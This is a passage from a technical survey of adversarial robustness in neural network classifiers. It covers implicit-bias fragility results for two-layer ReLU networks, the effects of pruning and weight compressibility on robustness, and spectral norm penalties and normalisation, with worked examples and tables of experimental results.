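A neuron receives 2 − 1 = 1 at its own example, so it is active, and −1 at every other example, so it is off. Each weight vector has length 2/√d, so a perturbation of length r changes what a neuron receives by at most 2r/√d. If r is below √d/2, the right neuron stays on and the others stay off, so the prediction cannot change. For inputs whose inner products are at most qd in absolute value, with q below 1, Vardi and colleagues prove a smaller radius of (1 − q)√d/4. Two orthogonal inputs of length √d are √(2d) apart, so if they have different labels, no classifier can guarantee a radius of more than about 0.71√d for both.

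Training instead finds KKT points, and at every KKT point a perturbation of length at most a constant multiple of √(d/m) changes the predicted class of every training example. The constant depends on c. The perturbation is a multiple of u = Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the attacker subtracts it from positive examples and adds it to negative ones.

### How the proof works

At a KKT point, each hidden neuron's weights are a combination of training inputs:

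wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ, and bⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ.

Here sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active at example i, 0 if it is off, and between 0 and 1 inclusive if it is exactly at the threshold. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the inner product of wⱼ with u is close to vⱼ · d · Σ λᵢsᵢⱼ. It is therefore positive for neurons that raise the score (positive vⱼ) and negative for neurons that lower it.

The perturbation moves a positive training example in the direction −u. Because the training examples are nearly orthogonal, each has an output margin of exactly 1, so the score starts at 1. During the move, the neurons with positive vⱼ receive less input, so they cannot raise the score, while those with negative vⱼ receive more. Some of the neurons with negative vⱼ may be off at first, but they are only slightly below their thresholds, and a short first part of the move brings them all to their thresholds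 or above. The rest of the move lowers the score by at least 2, to −1 or below, because these neurons must have enough combined weight to give the negative training examples their output margins. The vector u has length about √(md), and the move needs only a multiple of u of order 1/m, so its length is of order √(d/m).

The constants are small enough to matter. For 3,332 orthogonal inputs in 10,000 dimensions, split evenly between the classes, the perturbation in the proof is about 8.7 long, while the constructed network withstands any change shorter than 50.

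The perturbation depends only on the training data, not on the network's width or starting weights, so the same perturbation works on every two-layer network that training could converge to. This agrees with the common observation that adversarial examples transfer between models. The theorem also holds for every KKT point, however a developer arrives at it, so demanding the margin explicitly in the loss function and penalising ‖θ‖² would not avoid the result.

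### A case to check by hand

Let d = m = 10,000, and let the i-th input have the value 100 in coordinate i and zero everywhere else. The first 5,000 inputs are positive and the rest negative. The theorem allows only 3,333 orthogonal inputs in this many dimensions, so this case requires a direct check. Suppose also that the trained network has no biases. Write P for the sum of the first 5,000 coordinates and Q for the sum of the others. A network with two hidden neurons then classifies every example with an output margin of exactly 1:

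N(x) = ReLU(P/100) − ReLU(Q/100).

If the incoming and outgoing weights of each neuron have equal length, this network satisfies the KKT conditions for networks without biases, with every λᵢ equal to √2/10,000.

Subtracting 0.01 from each of the first 5,000 coordinates of a positive example and adding 0.01 to each of the others moves the example to this network's decision boundary. P falls from 100 to 50, Q rises from 0 to 50, and the score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so any further step in the same direction changes the class. The change has a Euclidean length of √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1. No shorter change reaches the boundary, so the input margin is exactly 1, which equals √(d/m). The same change lowers the score of the network with one neuron per example only from 1 to 0.9998.

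| | Two neurons, no biases | One neuron per example |
|---|---|---|
| Output margin | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 2.8 | 20,004 |
| Global Lipschitz constant | 1 | 2 |
| Input margin | 1 | at least 50 |

In this example the far more robust network has much larger weights and a larger global Lipschitz constant. Its slope reaches 2 only where all 10,000 neurons are active, which is very far from the data. Near a training input only one neuron is active, and the slope is 0.02. A certificate based on the global constant would guarantee a radius of only 0.5, a hundredth of the network's actual robust radius. The example clearly supports using the local constants that Hein and Andriushchenko favoured.

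The biases explain much of the difference in the sum of squares. Each bias of −1 keeps its neuron off at all the other examples, and the 10,000 biases together add 10,000 to the sum. Vardi and colleagues show that if one removes the biases from the robust network and halves its hidden weights, all the output margins are still 1 and ‖θ‖ is smaller. But every input now lies exactly at the threshold of every neuron except its own, so a small change can switch on thousands of them at once. A perturbation of length 2.83 is enough to change the score from 1 to −1.

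### Larger datasets and clusters

In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the theorem limits m to at most 1,024 examples when the inputs are exactly orthogonal, while the training set has 50,000 images. For random inputs, the limit falls below 20 because their inner products are typically about √d, or 55.

Vardi and colleagues relax the condition in a corollary that limits only the number of examples whose output margin is exactly 1. The full dataset can then be any size, but it is hard to know in advance how many examples will end up with that margin.

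Their experiments suggest that the effect extends well beyond the cases the theorem covers. They trained networks on randomly labelled random points in d dimensions, with d from 100 to 1,000, using up to d^1.5 examples (about 31,600 for d = 1,000). When there were more examples than the theorem allows, at least 92% of them still had output margins within 10% of the smallest. A single shared perturbation much shorter than √d changed the class of every example in this group. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. But because the labels were random, the networks could only memorise them, so the experiments don't measure robustness on new data.

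In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to inputs outside the training set. Their inputs come from k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d, and all inputs in a cluster share a label. They chose clusters that are far apart because no classifier can be robust if the classes nearly touch. Given at least k·(ln d)² training examples, every KKT point classifies new inputs correctly with high probability. Yet a shared perturbation of length O(√(d/k)) changes the predicted class of almost all of them, even though a network with one neuron per cluster can resist perturbations of length up to √d/8. The bound on the perturbation depends on the number of clusters instead of the number of examples, so the training set can be much larger than d.

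They explain the result by comparing the networks with a linear classifier that sums the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. Its score on a typical input is of order 1, but its slope is about √(k/d) because it responds to changes along all k centres at once. The trained ReLU networks are sensitive in the same way. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, lacks this sensitivity, and when the clusters are tight, an attacker needs a perturbation of order √d to fool it.

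The theorem of Frei and colleagues applies mainly in very high dimensions. With d = 10,000, orthogonal centres and noise of size 1/√d in each coordinate, its conditions allow at most k = 26 clusters. With 26 clusters, √(d/k) is about 20, which exceeds the √d/8 = 12.5 guaranteed for the robust network, so the theorem does not establish a gap in this case. With noise of size 1 in each coordinate, no number of clusters meets the conditions at d = 10,000.

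### Changing the activation function

These results depend on the ReLU. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced it with a polynomial version, called pReLU, on nearly the same clustered data:

ReLU(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹,

where p is now an exponent, and p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, this equals ReLU(w·x) multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1. A neuron therefore responds only weakly to inputs that point in a rather different direction.

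The paper compares two classifiers. The first has two neurons, each aligned with the average of one class, like the fragile network in the worked case. The second has one neuron per cluster and uses the polynomial activation. With K clusters and centres of length 1, the input margin is about 1/√K for the first classifier and, when p is at least 2, √2/2 for the second. The second margin is the best possible because it is half the distance between two centres.

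The difference comes from what an attacker gains by spreading a perturbation over several directions. Suppose a perturbation of length r consists of K equal steps along K different directions, so each step has length r/√K. With ordinary ReLUs, the effects of the steps add up to r√K, which grows with the number of clusters. With p = 2, the squares of the steps add up to r², so the attacker gains nothing by spreading the perturbation.

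Training may not find the robust classifier. If the weights start very small, each neuron first turns towards a weighted average of the examples that activate it. With the ordinary ReLU, all of these examples count equally, so the neuron approaches the class average. When p is at least 3, the examples closest in angle count most, and the neuron tends to settle on a single cluster. In 2024 Min and Vidal proved only part of this account, for the early phase of training on the exact cluster centres. They conjectured the final outcome and supported it with simulations of ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) report in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* that Min and Vidal have since proved that gradient flow finds robust classifiers for such data with polynomial activations.

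Min and Vidal also ran tests on real images, training two-layer networks to classify MNIST digits as even or odd. As p increased, accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks rose, and accuracy on unaltered digits improved slightly. They found a similar pattern for features that a pretrained network had extracted from Caltech256 photographs. The neurons in the MNIST networks did not learn individual digits, though, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement.

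### Changing the optimiser

The quantity to minimise is ‖θ‖² because the training algorithm is gradient descent. Other algorithms lead to other norms, as *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) proved for deep homogeneous networks. The theorem covers steepest descent, a family of methods that measure the size of a training step in different norms. Each method increases the output margin relative to the size of the weights in its own norm and, if the direction of the weights converges, reaches a KKT point of the corresponding minimisation problem. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, tends to keep the largest absolute weight small. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, tends to keep the sum of absolute weights small.

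Developers train most large networks with Adam or similar optimisers. On pairs of MNIST digits, Adam at first behaved like sign descent once it had fitted the training data. It began to favour the Euclidean norm only when the loss fell below about 10⁻⁷, which a typical training run would not reach. The fragility theorems for ‖θ‖² therefore may not describe networks trained with Adam.

Shampoo, another optimiser, is the most interesting for robustness because a simplified form of it raises the output margin relative to the spectral norm of each weight matrix. For a two-layer network with fixed output weights, the slope is at most the length of those output weights times the spectral norm of the hidden layer. A larger spectral margin therefore guarantees a larger input margin. In an experiment on MNIST, Shampoo reached a larger spectral margin than gradient descent or Adam, but Tsilivis and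 colleagues did not measure adversarial robustness.

### How fast training reaches its limit

All these theorems describe where training ends up after unlimited time. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied how long training takes to get there in perhaps the simplest case, a network with two hidden neurons and two training points, −1 and +1 on a line. The most robust solution puts the boundary at 0, with an input margin of 1, and here it is also the KKT point. Gradient descent approaches this solution, but for almost all starting weights with a training loss below 0.5, the input margin's shortfall from 1 after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t.

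The reason is visible in the formula for the boundary. If the hidden neurons have weights w₁ and w₂ and biases b₁ and b₂, the boundary eventually lies at

x\* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only like ln t. If the numerator is 1, the denominator must reach 100 before the boundary is within 0.01 of the best position, which takes more than 10⁴³ steps. Under a standard random initialisation, about a tenth of the successful runs had a numerator of at least 1. In these runs the boundary starts exactly at the best position, because the initialisation sets the biases to zero, but it then moves away and returns very slowly.

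In this example, slow convergence reduces the margin less in practice than the rate suggests. With a step size of 0.05, the denominator exceeds 10 within a million steps, so a run with a numerator of 1 already has more than 90% of the best input margin, and only the last few percent would take impractically long to gain. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since they can contain the same slow dynamics, but they have not proved this or shown how much robustness would be lost.

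Slow convergence also limits what the negative results imply. Vardi and colleagues trained their networks to a loss below 10⁻³⁰, raising the learning rate throughout, to get close to a KKT point. A network whose training stops much earlier may still be far from a KKT point.

### From two layers to many

The two-layer theorems show that small weights and a fixed output margin do not guarantee robustness, even if the classes are far apart, the network is wide enough to represent a robust solution, and accuracy on new data is high. They also show that fragility can result from the choice among solutions that all fit the data, rather than from a lack of data or capacity.

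It is still uncertain whether the same mechanism explains the fragility of deep image classifiers. Lyu and Li's theorem covers deep homogeneous networks, but the proofs of fragility rely on the simple form of the KKT conditions for networks with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the gradient for a first-layer weight also depends on all the later layers, and Vardi and colleagues leave that case open. Most practical networks are also not homogeneous, because they have biases in several layers. Lyu and Li saw the normalised margin rise during training in networks with biases, including a VGG network on CIFAR-10, but had no proof for that case. Natural images are also far from orthogonal.

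In the worked two-layer case, the robust solution needs a sum of squared weights about 7,000 times that of the fragile one. Some evidence from deep networks fits this pattern, since the adversarially trained networks of Xiao and colleagues also had larger weight norms than ordinary ones. Adversarial training with any ℓ2 budget above 1 would rule out the two-neuron solution, no matter how its weights are rescaled.

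## Pruning, sparsity and low-rank weights

In the worked case with 10,000 training inputs, the fragile network had two hidden neurons and the robust one had 10,000. Developers compress networks to save memory and computation, which pushes them towards the smaller design. They often do this by pruning, which means setting some weights to zero. Several groups have nevertheless reported that pruning makes networks harder to fool. The results conflict partly because people use the word "pruning" for different operations.

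Unstructured pruning removes single weights, usually those with the smallest absolute values, and the share of weights removed is called the sparsity. Structured pruning deletes rows of a weight matrix, which removes whole neurons or, in a convolutional network, whole filters (small blocks of weights that the network slides across the image). Low-rank compression keeps the k largest singular values of a weight matrix and sets the rest to zero, so the layer responds to only k directions of its input. Developers usually fine-tune the network afterwards, training the remaining weights a little longer.

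Deleting a row from a fixed matrix can't raise its spectral norm, and deleting the smallest singular values leaves the norm unchanged, but setting a single weight to zero can raise it. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of √2 (about 1.41). If the −1 becomes 0, the norm rises to about 1.62, because the two rows are no longer at right angles.

### Removing single weights

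Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, made an early case for sparsity. For linear classifiers, sparse weights tend to help against ℓ∞ attacks, as the L1 penalty did, but not against ℓ2 attacks. If the two classes are equally common and the classifier has the same accuracy t on both, the average distance to the boundary, counting misclassified inputs as zero, is

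(t/2) · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average correctly classified inputs of the two classes. For a given accuracy, this is largest when w points along the difference between the averages, however many of its entries are zero.

Guo and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion for deep ReLU networks. They assumed that each weight is deleted at random with a fixed probability, and proved that the expected local Lipschitz constant is at most c·(1 − η), where c depends on the size of the weights before deletion and η rises with the sparsity of every layer.

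The proof gives little support for pruning, though. The factor 1 − η comes from the chance that random deletion cuts off every neuron in the last hidden layer. The network then gives the same output for every input, which makes it perfectly robust but useless. In a layer of 100 neurons with 100 active inputs each, randomly deleting 90% of the weights cuts off the whole layer with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸, so the guaranteed improvement is practically zero.

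The experiments by Guo and colleagues are better evidence. Moderately sparse networks resisted attacks better than dense ones, while very sparse networks did worse, in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. But the experiments used FGSM, which takes a single step, and DeepFool, which looks for a short ℓ2 perturbation by treating the boundary as locally flat. Both attacks are weak compared with AutoAttack. Guo and colleagues also mention two other studies from the same year that drew opposite conclusions about pruning.

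Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, cite a 2019 result in which networks with up to about 96% of their weights removed were more accurate under attack than the originals. Their own paper concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to choose actions that earn reward. The attacker changes each observation the policy receives by up to ε. They prove that the loss of reward is at most a constant times ε times

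L̃ = the product over all layers of min{ ‖W‖_F, √(‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖∞) },

assuming activation functions that, like the ReLU, never move two points further apart. ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm, and ‖W‖₁ and ‖W‖∞ are the largest sums of absolute values in any column and any row. Setting a weight to zero cannot raise any of these norms, so pruning cannot raise L̃.

Pruning can still raise the Lipschitz constant itself, because L̃ is only an upper bound on it. Removing the −1 from the 2×2 matrix above lowers L̃ from 2 to 1.73 but raises the spectral norm from 1.41 to 1.62. The paper's title therefore overstates the theorem, since pruning can make the policy less robust even though it cannot weaken the guarantee.

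The guarantee is also very loose. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, a common setting, no attack can reduce the total reward by more than 200 times the largest possible reward for one step. For a policy with discrete actions and a budget of 0.1, the bound is below that limit only if L̃ is less than about 0.4. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that training between pruning steps may enlarge the weights again.

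They also trained policies for three simulated walking robots and attacked them with random noise and with three methods tailored to the policy. At moderate sparsity, they report up to 25% higher certified robustness. When not attacked, the policies kept at least 95% of their performance. These attacks are a reasonable test, but policies that control a few joints may not behave like image classifiers.

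Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026) report a more striking result for images in *Domain-Aware Pruning*. Their method is designed for networks that will be used on unfamiliar kinds of images. It learns which weights of a trained ResNet-50 to keep, without changing their values, and favours those whose gradients have the same sign across several kinds of training images. They used PGD to attack both the dense original and a version with 80% of its weights removed, on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

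| Budget | Dense, familiar kinds | Pruned, familiar kinds | Dense, unfamiliar kind | Pruned, unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.0% | 96.2% | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 81.0% | 91.4% | 61.7% | 75.9% |
| 1/255 | 65.0% | 85.0% | 46.1% | 65.0% |
| 2/255 | 35.5% | 69.3% | 24.4% | 46.2% |
| 4/255 | 15.7% | 40.7% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| 8/255 | 5.7% | 12.4% | 4.4% | 4.1% |

On familiar kinds of images, the pruned network does about as well at each perturbation budget as the dense network does at half that budget. Pruning may have roughly doubled the typical input margin, or it may only have made adversarial examples harder for the attack to find. PGD ran for only five steps at the two smallest budgets and ten at the others, and the tests did not include AutoAttack or any other attack that would expose gradient masking.

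The baseline was also weak because the dense network had no defence. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, both networks fail on most images, and the sparse network loses its advantage on the unfamiliar kind. Sazdar and colleagues did not attack a network pruned by weight size, so we can't tell whether the sparsity or their way of choosing weights made the difference.

Pruning an adversarially trained network seems to have little effect on its robustness. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, removed the smallest weights from a small adversarially trained MNIST network and retrained it. Under 40-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, accuracy was 91.2% without pruning, 92.3% at 20% sparsity, 91.3% at 40%, 92.3% at 60% and 89.6% at 80%. Accuracy varied by about one percentage point across the five runs of each setting, so only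 the 80% result hints at a loss. MNIST is an easy task that leaves the network plenty of spare capacity.

### Compressibility and the spectral norm

Structured and low-rank compression work best on networks whose weight is concentrated in a few neurons or a few directions. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue that this concentration makes a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, whether or not it is compressed.

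They define compressibility for any list of numbers θ. Keep the k entries with the largest absolute values, set the others to zero, and call the result θₖ. The share that is lost is

ε = ‖θ − θₖ‖ / ‖θ‖.

This ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget. A list is highly compressible if ε is small even for a small k. The spread β describes how unequal the kept entries are, with the smallest equal to (1 − β) times the largest. If the norm is the sum of absolute values and k = 2, the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both lose 2/14, or about 14%, of their norm, but their spreads are 0.8 and 0.

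Applied to the sums of absolute weights in each row of a matrix, the definition measures neuron compressibility. Applied to the singular values, it measures spectral compressibility, or how close the matrix is to having low rank. For a layer with h inputs and h outputs, Barsbey and colleagues prove that

‖W‖₂ ≤ ((1 − ε)/(1 − β)) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F.

Here ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm, ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm, k is the number of dominant singular values, ε is the lost share of the singular values, and β is their spread. The bound includes the Frobenius norm to account for scale separately, because multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the spectral norm but not the compressibility.

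Each of the k dominant singular values is at least (1 − β) times the largest one, ‖W‖₂, so their sum is at least k(1 − β)‖W‖₂. Their sum is also exactly (1 − ε) times the sum of all the singular values, and that total is at most √h · ‖W‖_F. Dividing by k(1 − β) gives the bound.

An upper bound that rises with compressibility doesn't prove that the spectral norm rises. The better evidence is a lower bound in the paper's appendix:

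‖W‖₂ ≥ √((1 − hε²)/k) · ‖W‖_F.

Suppose again that a 100×100 matrix has a Frobenius norm of 1, and that k of its singular values are equal and the rest are zero, so that ε and β are both 0.

| Nonzero singular values (k) | Lower bound | Spectral norm | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The lower bound is exact in all three cases. The upper bound is uninformative in the last two because the spectral norm can never exceed the Frobenius norm, which is 1. The lower bound is also uninformative once ε reaches 1/√h, which is 0.1 for this matrix, so it is useful only for matrices that are very close to low rank.

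### How a few directions amplify an attack

A matrix W acts on a perturbation a by splitting it into components along its singular directions vᵢ and multiplying each component by the singular value σᵢ:

Wa = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …,

where the uᵢ are the corresponding output directions. An attacker who puts the whole perturbation along v₁ gets the full factor σ₁. An ordinary image usually spreads over many directions and gains much less from a large σ₁.

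For the 100×100 matrix, an image vector of length 1 with equal components along all 100 directions produces an output of length 0.1, however the singular values are distributed. If all the singular values are 0.1, a perturbation of length 0.1 changes the output by 0.01, a tenth of the output's length. If a single singular value of 1 dominates, a perturbation of the same length along that direction changes the output by 0.1, as much as the image itself contributes.

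The earlier two-layer case follows the same pattern. The robust network's hidden layer multiplies every coordinate by 0.02, so its 10,000 singular values are all equal and it is as hard to approximate at low rank as a matrix can be. The fragile network's hidden layer has only two nonzero singular values.

When the attack is measured in ℓ∞, neurons have the role of singular directions. The relevant norm is then ‖W‖∞, the most that an ℓ∞ change of size 1 can move any one neuron's input. This norm grows when a few neurons hold most of the weight. But the corresponding bound shrinks if the weights within each neuron are sparse, so the same theory predicts that removing individual weights can improve robustness where removing whole neurons reduces it.

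In a network of several layers, the amplified perturbation fades unless it also lines up with a sensitive direction of the next layer. The full bound includes a factor for this alignment. Barsbey and colleagues compared the bound with the measured increase in loss under attack for networks with two hidden layers, trained to sort MNIST digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The bound was about ten times too high, but its correlation with the measured increase was 0.947.

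### Experiments on compressible networks

To separate concentration from scale, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, holding that layer's Frobenius norm fixed and penalising the sum of its singular values. With the norm fixed, this penalty favours a few large singular values over many small ones. As they strengthened the penalty, the network tolerated the removal of more singular values, but its accuracy under attack fell sharply. The adversarial perturbations also pointed increasingly along the leading singular directions.

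In a CIFAR-10 example with a compressible network, PGD converged to a strong singular direction within six steps. An attack with access only to the logits, which estimated gradients from random queries, also found such a direction in about 200 steps.

Larger networks gave similar results. Group lasso, a penalty that drives whole neurons towards zero, reduced the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of a network with four hidden layers and fixed Frobenius norms. Forcing the network's weight matrices to have low rank also reduced it. ResNet18 networks with ordinary weight decay instead of fixed norms followed the same trend, except that the weakest neuron penalties slightly improved robust accuracy. The trend held under AutoAttack and the gradient-free Square Attack.

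For networks without adversarial training, these tests used perturbation budgets of 2/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.125 in ℓ2, a quarter of the usual values. The smaller budgets were needed because accuracy at the usual ones could already be zero, so the tests could not have shown a penalty reducing robustness. After ordinary training, a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, classified 11.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 2/255 and none at 8/255.

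The clearest figures come from two pretrained transformers that Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned with group lasso: a ViT on CIFAR-10 and a related design called Swin on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Penalty strength | ViT, unaltered images | ViT, attacked | Swin, unaltered images | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
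| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The strongest penalty lowered Swin's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on unaltered images and 30.1 points under attack, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have missed almost all of the damage. Light penalties reduced accuracy under attack by only two or three points.

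Barsbey and colleagues found the same effect in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned it on captioned photographs with a sparsity penalty, then used it to classify ImageNet pictures without training it on the ImageNet classes. Its accuracy under attack fell as the penalty grew. The weakness also carried over to a new task when they trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, froze everything except the final layer and retrained that layer for CIFAR-10.

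Adversarial training, with PGD examples making up half of each batch, made networks more robust overall, so they could be tested at the full attack budgets of 8/255 and 0.5. Compressibility still reduced their robustness by a similar proportion.

Universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many different images, test the mechanism more specifically. Concentrated weights should make a network sensitive and give all images the same weak direction, while large weights alone should only make it sensitive. In the experiments, as predicted, raising the Frobenius norm reduced robustness only to perturbations made for individual images, while raising neuron compressibility also made the network vulnerable to universal ones. Training against universal perturbations made the dominant neurons more equal in size.

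Fixing the Frobenius norm isolates the effect of concentration but leaves out a possible benefit of compression. Ordinary group lasso both shrinks and concentrates the weights, and it slightly improved the robustness of ResNet18 at very low strength but reduced it at higher strengths. An L1 penalty on individual weights offset the damage from neuron compressibility, as the theory predicts, but not the damage from low rank.

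### Choosing weights for robustness

Pruning by size does not account for a weight's effect under attack. HYDRA, a method from 2020, learns an importance score for every weight. It starts from an adversarially trained network, holds the weights fixed, and optimises the scores to minimise the network's adversarial training loss when only the highest-scoring weights remain.

Keeping or dropping a weight is a binary choice with no useful gradient, so the update treats it as if it changed smoothly with the weight's score. The pruned network then undergoes adversarial fine-tuning. HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer. Its successor HARP also learns how much to remove from each layer, as Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*.

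A small change in the scores can change which weights are kept. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is meant to make this choice more stable. At each step, it shifts the scores slightly in the direction that raises the adversarial loss, computes the update there, and then undoes the shift. This favours scores that still work well after small changes. The table gives robust accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

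| Sparsity | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP | HARP | HARP with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47.55% | 48.30% | 48.86% | 50.10% |
| 90% | 46.76% | 47.27% | 49.47% | 50.34% |
| 95% | 42.95% | 44.21% | 48.29% | 49.50% |
| 99% | 36.10% | 37.24% | 42.24% | 42.98% |

S2AP adds between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points. For HYDRA, results varied by about that much between runs, so the gain is uncertain. The gains for HARP are clearer, but they may come partly from fine-tuning, which S2AP also changes by training against small worst-case changes to the weights.

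Sparsity has a much larger effect. HARP loses little up to 95% sparsity, then about six points between 95% and 99%. HYDRA declines earlier, probably because it cannot prune less in the layers that need more weights. Between 80% and 99% sparsity, HYDRA's accuracy on unaltered images falls only from 80.73% to 80.51%, but the share of those correct predictions that remain correct under the attack falls from 59% to 45%. Extreme pruning can therefore damage robustness specifically, even after adversarial fine-tuning.

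Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023), in *Samples on Thin Ice*, re-evaluated three leading adversarial pruning methods and found all three less robust than reported. Images misclassified after pruning had typically been close to the dense network's decision boundary. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial pruning*, then sorted the existing methods by when and how they prune, and retested them under the same conditions. Barsbey and colleagues describe these methods' advantage over pruning by weight size in such benchmarks as marginal.

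When robustness-aware pruning works, it may be partly because it avoids concentrating the weights. Barsbey and colleagues found that HARP and grouped kernel pruning both ended with smaller ‖W‖∞ norms than their baselines, although neither method is designed to control this norm. The HARP comparison is less informative because its baseline had ordinary rather than adversarial training, but grouped kernel pruning involves no adversarial training.

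### How much to remove

For a developer who needs a small network, the safest option in these results is to prune individual weights from an adversarially trained network and then fine-tune it on adversarial examples. With a method like HARP, the network loses little robustness on CIFAR-10 up to about 95% sparsity, but the loss is substantial at 99%. Without adversarial training, moderate sparsity may widen the input margin somewhat, but most of the evidence comes from weak attacks, and the gains nearly vanish at the usual perturbation budgets.

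Removing filters is riskier. Barsbey and colleagues pruned filters from two adversarially trained ResNet18 networks, one of them trained to be compressible. The compressible network tolerated heavy pruning much better, but at every pruning level it was less accurate than the other network had been before pruning, with or without an attack. Even with fine-tuning after pruning, robustness still fell faster than ordinary accuracy.

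Two changes reduced the loss. The first let the share of filters removed vary between layers, so that each layer lost the same proportion ε of its total filter norm. The second penalised differences in size among the largest 5% of filters during training, which lowers the spread β without making the network less compressible. Barsbey and colleagues doubt that such measures can remove the danger completely, and suggest combining moderate pruning with other kinds of compression, such as storing each weight with fewer digits.

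## Spectral normalisation and penalties on input gradients

Weight decay and pruning change a network's sensitivity only indirectly. Other methods measure the sensitivity during training and reduce it. Some limit the spectral norm of each weight matrix, while others limit how steeply the whole network's loss or logits change at each training image. In the forms described here, these methods do not give a useful certificate of robustness, so the evidence for them comes from testing the trained networks against attacks.

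### Limiting the norm of each layer

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added the squared spectral norms of the layers to the training loss:

average loss + (λ/2) · (σ(W₁)² + σ(W₂)² + …),

where σ(W) is the spectral norm of W. The difference from weight decay shows up in the gradient. As in the pruning section, a matrix is a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, one for each singular value. Weight decay adds λ times the whole sum to the gradient, while the spectral penalty adds only the term with the largest singular value. Suppose a matrix has singular values 2 and 1, and the step size times λ is 0.01. One step of weight decay shrinks them to 1.98 and 0.99. One step of the spectral penalty shrinks the 2 to 1.98 and leaves the 1 alone, so the layer loses less information about its input.

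Yoshida and Miyato wanted to improve accuracy on new data and did not test their networks against adversarial attacks. On CIFAR-10, a VGG network trained with very large batches reached 88.5% accuracy with the spectral penalty, 86.3% with weight decay and 85.8% with neither.

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, did aim at robustness. They used the penalty

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

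where I is the identity matrix and the norm is the Frobenius norm. Apart from a constant, this equals (β/2) times the sum of (σᵢ² − 1)² over all singular values, so it pulls small singular values up to 1 as well as large ones down. After each ordinary training step, the method takes one step to reduce the penalty:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

A singular value σ then becomes (1 + β)σ − βσ³. With β = 0.5, a value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two. Brau and colleagues point out that with this β, the update is a standard algorithm for finding an orthogonal matrix, stopped early. Running it to the end after every training step would take too much computation, so the norms stay close to 1 but are not strictly bounded. Later designs make the layers exactly orthogonal.

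*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced spectral normalisation, which divides W by its largest singular value, σ(W), whenever the network runs. The method was designed for image generators trained against a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Limiting the discriminator's slope makes this training more stable. Unlike the orthogonality penalty, the division preserves the ratios between the singular values, so 4, 2 and 1 become 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

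### Power iteration

Computing all the singular values of every layer at every training step would be slow. Spectral penalties and spectral normalisation therefore estimate the largest one by power iteration. Starting from a random vector v of length 1, one round consists of

u = Wv / ‖Wv‖, then v = Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖,

and the estimate of the spectral norm is u·(Wv).

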